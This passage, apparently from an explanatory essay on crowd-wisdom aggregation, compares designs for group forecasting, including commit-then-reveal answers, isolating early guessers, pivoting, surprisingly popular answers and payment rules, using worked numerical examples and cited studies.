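The organiser should normally average the members' first answers, but someone who will hear from only one member is better off with that member's revised answer. Suppose ten doctors estimate a patient's risk with independent errors of variance 1, and each then moves halfway to the group's average. Each doctor's error variance falls to about 0.33, so a patient who sees only one of them should get that doctor's revised estimate. But the average of the ten first estimates has an error variance of 0.10, so a patient who can get that average should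 use it instead.

Doctors who move less than the others gain influence over the average of the revised estimates, but revising only once limits that influence. When nine members move 90% of the way to the average and the tenth ignores it, the average of their revised answers is worth 9.3 independent judgments. In the first section, where the same group's revised answers kept feeding back into the average, that average was worth only 3.3.

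Averaging members' revised answers can be more accurate than averaging their first answers if members exchange evidence as well as numbers, as the Good Judgment Project's teams did, or if the most accurate members revise least. An organiser who has stored both sets of answers can check which average was more accurate on past questions.

This design makes everyone answer twice, and members may enter a careless first answer if only the revised one earns them anything. It also works less well on questions that stay open for months, because first answers go out of date and eventually few people are left who know the subject and haven't seen the aggregate.

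### Keeping some members uninformed

When people answer in turn, the organiser can have the first few guess without hearing one another. Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls these people "guinea pigs" and evaluates the strategy for a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and for a firm that wants to sell a product. His doctoral thesis, *Theories of Learning in Economics* (2000), gives the example of a government deciding whether to release a new drug to a select group of doctors first.

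The table shows roughly how many people the organiser should isolate to minimise wrong guesses across the whole line. In the urn game, an isolated player is right 67% of the time, slightly less often than a player late in an ordinary line, but each extra isolated guess gives everyone who comes later better evidence.

| People in the line | Wrong guesses with no isolation | Best number to isolate | Wrong guesses with isolation |
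|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29 | 20 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 2,860 | 90 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 286,000 | 160 | 60 |

The best number grows with the logarithm of the group's size, rising by only about 70 each time the group becomes a hundred times larger. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) traces this general rule to research on how long to try out uncertain options before settling on one.

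They also studied a line with no known end, where some people, chosen at random, ignore the others and nobody knows who they are. The best policy is for the person at position t to ignore the others with probability c/t. In the urn game, their formula puts c at about 35, so the first 35 people all go by their own ball. The person at position 100 has about a 35% chance of doing so, and the person at position 1,000 has about a 3.5% chance. Far down the line, the chance of a wrong guess is about 12/t, or roughly 1.2% at position 1,000. Wrong cascades would last longer if fewer people ignored the others, but if more did, their own mistakes would become the main source of error.

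*Information Cascades on Arbitrary Topologies* (2016) found a similar pattern in random networks where people see only their neighbours' choices. Too much or too little sharing leaves a fixed fraction of the population wrong, but at the best level of sharing, the number of people who are wrong grows at most logarithmically with the population. Slower growth is impossible, even if a coordinator tells each person whether to consult their neighbours.

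These results all assume that private signals are independent and right more often than not. If most people's first instinct is wrong, having more people answer in isolation makes the group more likely to start with the wrong answer.

### Reviews that keep people experimenting

Isolation is harder to arrange when people have to buy something to learn about it. If the first reviews are poor, nobody else buys the product, so no new reviews appear. *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2024) models customers who buy only for their own benefit but write reviews to help later customers.

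Suppose a product costs £9 and is worth £12 on average if it is good and £6 if it is bad. Customers will buy it if they think it is at least 50% likely to be good. An honest review of a mildly disappointing experience might lower that chance to 48%. The next customer would then expect to lose 12p and wouldn't buy, so nobody would learn any more about the product. If it is good, every later customer misses out on an average gain of £3.

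In this model, the best reviews describe very good and very bad experiences accurately but are vague about moderate ones. A mildly good experience and a mildly bad one can lead to the same vague review, so the next customer has enough reason to buy. Some customers therefore buy a product they would have refused if they had known everything the reviewer knew.

Vague reviews also lose information permanently, because later customers never learn what the reviewer experienced. A platform could avoid this by keeping the full record and giving each customer only a recommendation. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) works out how much a planner in this position should disclose. Both studies are theoretical, so they don't show how real customers would react to such a policy.

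### Asking for probabilities or reasons

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strong a member's evidence is or where it came from. A probability shows the strength but not the source, so the organiser can't tell whether several forecasts of 75% rest on the same report or on different ones unless members also name their sources.

Announcing probabilities prevents cascades among ideal players of the urn game, but it makes herding worse if people treat each announcement as new evidence. The organiser can reduce this problem by asking members to report their own evidence separately from their overall opinion. In the urn game, each player would announce the colour of the ball they drew.

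Letting people say that they don't know can also help. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers. Ten know the right answer and the other 91 have no idea. If everyone has to vote, the majority is right about 85% of the time, because the guesses sometimes outweigh the ten informed votes. If the 91 abstain, the majority is always right. The experiment in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* gave participants an incentive to report honestly when they were unsure, but confident wrong answers were still common.

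Reasons take time to write and read, and they help only if members know different things. A detailed but faulty argument can also mislead people more than a bare answer would, as happened with GPT-4o in the debate experiments.

### Evening out influence

A few prominent members can dominate a group even if everyone answers honestly. Averaging first answers avoids this by giving each member the same weight. If members must discuss the question before their final answer, the organiser can instead control whose answers each member sees. Becker and colleagues did this by fixing the pattern of connections in their equal networks, and the local AIs in the previous section did it by keeping one group's beliefs from overwhelming another's.

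Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmically Mediating Communication to Enhance Collective Decision-making in Online Social Networks*, tested algorithms that change the connections as people talk. They recruited 704 people and put them in 44 groups of 16. Each group forecast ten events, such as whether Bitcoin would be worth less than $30,000 on 8 February 2021. Members first gave a probability and a short reason, then revised both four times after seeing some of the others' answers. In a quarter of the groups the connections stayed fixed, and in the rest one of three algorithms rearranged them between rounds:

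- The "mean-extreme" algorithm checks whether the group's average is above or below 50%. If it is below, the three people with the highest forecasts get to see the lowest one. If it is above, the three with the lowest forecasts see the highest one. This pulls outliers towards the rest.
- The "polarize" algorithm stops the people with the highest and lowest forecasts from seeing anyone else's, and shows each of their forecasts to two people near the middle. This preserves disagreement.
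- The "scheduling" algorithm pairs people so that nobody meets the same partner twice. If they pass on everything they have heard, each person has information from 2, 4, 8 and finally all 16 members.

In the planned comparison, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four arrangements (p = 0.503). Burton and colleagues then ran an unplanned analysis comparing each group's accuracy before and after communication. By this measure, the "polarize" groups did better than the groups with fixed connections by about 0.03 in squared error (p = 0.044). But the differences between arrangements were not significant when the researchers measured error in two other ways.

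The groups may have had too little information for any network to preserve. Their final average forecast was on the right side of 50% in only 228 of 440 cases. With fixed connections, the average squared error was 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 a group would get by always answering 50%. In those groups, communication raised the squared error by about 0.02, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

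Simulations suggest that the best algorithm depends on what people believe at the start. When the simulated members began with sound beliefs, "mean-extreme" and "scheduling" generally helped and "polarize" did harm. When they all began with a strong bias against the truth, "mean-extreme" often did harm and "polarize" helped slightly more often. In further simulations that used real people's first answers to 54 estimation questions, all four arrangements were about equally accurate on average, although "mean-extreme" did best on 31 questions and "polarize" on 15. An organiser who doesn't know whether the group starts out biased therefore can't tell which algorithm to use. Evening out influence also has a drawback when some members know more than others.

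### Paying for what a member adds

Members who are paid for accuracy can earn money by copying an accurate aggregate. A better rule pays them only for improving on the aggregate, as Galanis's sponsored market for AI traders did. This rule also gives people a reason to look for new information, which few other designs do. For product reviews, where there is no price to improve on, Smirnov and Starkov mention a 1999 proposal by Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser to pay people for their evaluations.

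One study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and draw out more of what forecasters know. Markets differ from averages in several ways, though, so the payment rule may not be the only cause of these additional gains.

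Members can still earn money by copying if the organiser measures improvement against an old aggregate. Suppose the old aggregate is 50%, but members can see that the others have since moved to 70%. If 70% is the right probability, a member who copies it earns about £8 on average under the rule in Galanis's market, without adding any information.

Members can also gain by copying if the organiser rewards each of them for how much worse the group's average would have been without them. Suppose three people forecast 50%, 50% and 90%, and the event happens. The average is 63%. Without the third person it would have been 50%, so that person reduced the squared error by 0.116. If a fourth person copies the 90%, the average rises to 70%, and removing either of the two high forecasts would raise the squared error by 0.044. The copier and the original forecaster now earn the same reward, which is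 less than half of what the original forecaster earned before. People who expect others to copy them therefore have less reason to do the research.

Paying people in turn for each improvement to the price can make them hold back. Suppose a contract pays if two coins match, each coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each of two traders sees one coin. The starting price is 0.52. The first trader can move it only to 0.60 or 0.40, and earns about £2 on average in Galanis's market. The second trader can then work out both coins, and earns about £67 by moving the price to 0 or 1. Each trader would therefore rather go second, even though both coins are equally necessary. If both had instead seen the same decisive evidence, the first to trade would earn everything, so they would hurry.

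Collecting sealed answers from everyone at once removes the advantage of waiting, but the organiser then needs another way to divide the reward. All of these rules also eventually need a reliable answer. For example, an organiser can't pay people for improving a song chart without an accepted measure of how good the songs are.

### Pivoting away from shared information

None of the designs so far removes an error that everyone had before answering, such as one from a news report they all read or an AI they all consulted. To address this, Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask each member for an estimate and a prediction of the average of everyone else's estimates. Their method, called pivoting, uses the difference between the two to work out which way the shared information has pulled the group.

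Suppose the truth is 50. Everyone in a large group has seen the same evidence, which supports an estimate of 60. Each person also has a private signal, and these signals average 50. People give the shared evidence and their own signal equal weight, so their estimates average 55.

When people predict what others will say, they know that the others have also seen the 60, but they have to guess the others' private signals. Each person's best guess is their own estimate of the truth. These estimates average 55, so the predictions average 57.5, halfway between 55 and 60. The predictions are closer to the shared evidence than the estimates are because people know the shared evidence but not one another's signals.

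The simplest version, the minimal pivot, moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the gap between them:

minimal pivot = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

In the example, this gives 55 + (55 − 57.5) = 52.5, which removes half of the error. Removing all of it requires knowing v, the share of people who have private information multiplied by the weight they give it. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) gives Palley and Soll's formula for this case, which divides the gap by v before adding it. Here v is 0.5, so the result is 55 − 2.5/0.5 = 50.

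Organisers seldom know v, so Rilling proposes always adding twice the gap, which he calls the neutral pivot. In a large group that fits the model, the minimal pivot multiplies the error of the simple average by 1 − v, and the neutral pivot multiplies it by 1 − 2v. Twice the gap is therefore the largest fixed correction that never makes the error bigger than that of the simple average. The table shows results for three values of v when the truth is 50 and the shared evidence indicates 60.

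| v | Average estimate | Average prediction | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58 | 59.6 | 56.4 | 54.8 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 52 | 53.6 | 50.4 | 48.8 |

Rilling compared the methods on twelve sets of published data, including calorie estimates, grocery prices, basketball results and general knowledge questions. Both pivots beat the simple average on all twelve, but the gains varied widely. On calories, the typical error fell from 419 to 399 with the minimal pivot and to 382 with the neutral pivot. In one experiment on biased coins, where everyone had some private information, the error fell from 7.5 to 5.3 with either method. On the later rounds of a basketball tournament, it fell only from 0.436 to 0.429 with the minimal pivot and to 0.423 with the neutral pivot.

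The neutral pivot was the most accurate of the seven methods on eight of the twelve sets. The "surprising overshoot" method, which Peker published in 2023, was the most accurate on the other four. It counts how many people predicted an average higher than the actual average. If 70% did, it takes the estimate that is higher than 30% of the others.

Pivoting assumes that people can tell which of their information others also have. If they expect everyone to agree with them, their predictions match their estimates and there is no gap from which to calculate a correction. The same happens if members have seen the group's average, because they will all predict the number they saw. The organiser therefore has to collect both estimates and predictions before showing anyone the aggregate.

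Pivoting can also make an estimate worse if the shared evidence is right and the private signals are misleading. If the truth in the example had been 60, the minimal pivot would have moved the estimate from 55 to 52.5, further from the truth. In Palley and Soll's experiments with biased coins, people's answers drifted towards 50%, perhaps because they expected coins to be fair. As a result, pivoting helped less when a coin nearly always landed on the same side.

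*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* disputes part of the reasoning behind these methods, arguing that overcounting shared information doesn't fully explain why averages are inefficient. It shows that averages are also underconfident, which pivoting doesn't always fix. If two people with different evidence both say 75%, and each predicts that the other will say 75%, there is no gap between judgments and predictions for pivoting to adjust for.

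### Surprisingly popular answers

Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a related method for questions with a fixed list of answers. In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *A solution to the single question crowd wisdom problem*, they argue that ordinary votes favour widely shared knowledge over specialised knowledge. Under their method, members vote and predict how others will vote, and the winner is the answer that gets more votes than the group predicted.

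Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 60% say "yes", and they expect 90% of the group to agree with them. The 40% who say "no" know that the mistake is common, so they expect 70% to say "yes". The average prediction is therefore 82% for "yes" and 18% for "no". "No" is the surprisingly popular answer because it gets 40% of the votes, more than predicted.

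The method works here because the people who are right also know that most others are wrong. Suppose instead that those who say "no" are only guessing and expect 40% of people to say "yes", while those who say "yes" expect 70%. The average prediction for "yes" is then 58%, below the actual 60%, so the method wrongly picks "yes". People who know how the method works could also cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win.

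### Selecting members who resist influence

A commit-then-reveal system stores each member's first and revised answers, so it also shows how far each member's answer moved. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, used that distance to pick out members who might know more than the rest. Unlike a ranking by past accuracy, their method needs no data from earlier questions.

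A reanalysis of the Zurich experiment measured how far each student moved towards the others' answers on a logarithmic scale. Someone who first says 200 km, sees a group answer of 800 km and changes to 400 km has moved halfway, because going from 200 to 400 and from 400 to 800 are both doublings. The average student moved 53% of the way, but many hardly moved and many moved almost the whole way.

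Madirolas and de Polavieja removed students one at a time, starting with those who had changed their estimates most. They then combined the averages of the remaining groups, giving more weight to those that differed most clearly from the whole crowd's average. For the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, this gave 714 km, compared with 302 km for the whole crowd and a true length of 734 km. Two variants gave 689 km and 780 km. Looking for clusters of resistant students instead gave between 422 km and 512 km, so the improvement depends heavily on the procedure. Selecting students by their stated confidence did not improve the estimates.

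It is hard to know how well this would work elsewhere, because the researchers developed and tested the method on the same data. The crowd's average was also too low on all six Zurich questions, so any procedure that tended to raise it would have looked good. People may hold firm because they are stubborn or confidently wrong, and members who learn that holding firm gives them influence could refuse to revise their answers for that reason alone.

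### Matching designs to harms

None of these designs adds information that the members lack. That requires new evidence, such as the results of running code, which Liao and colleagues used in their tool-checked votes. The table shows which harms each design can reduce and which it leaves in place.

| Design | Can reduce | Cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Commit before seeing | Copying, and the extra weight of early answers | Errors from sources that everyone used |
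| Isolate early members | Wrong cascades | Mistakes that most people make on their own |
| Vague reviews or selective recommendations | People giving up on an option too early | Poor information from those who do try it |
| Probabilities and reasons | Loss of detail, and repeated counting if people name their sources | Persuasive but wrong arguments |
| Equal influence or rewired networks | Domination by a few members | A bias that most members share |
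| Payment for improvement | Lack of effort, and copying when the baseline is current | Holding back, or questions with no reliable answer |
| Pivoting | Too much weight on shared evidence | Misleading private evidence |
| Surprisingly popular answers | A common mistake that an informed minority recognises | A mistake that nobody recognises |
| Selecting resistant members | Too little weight on informed members, if they are the ones who resist | Confident mistakes |
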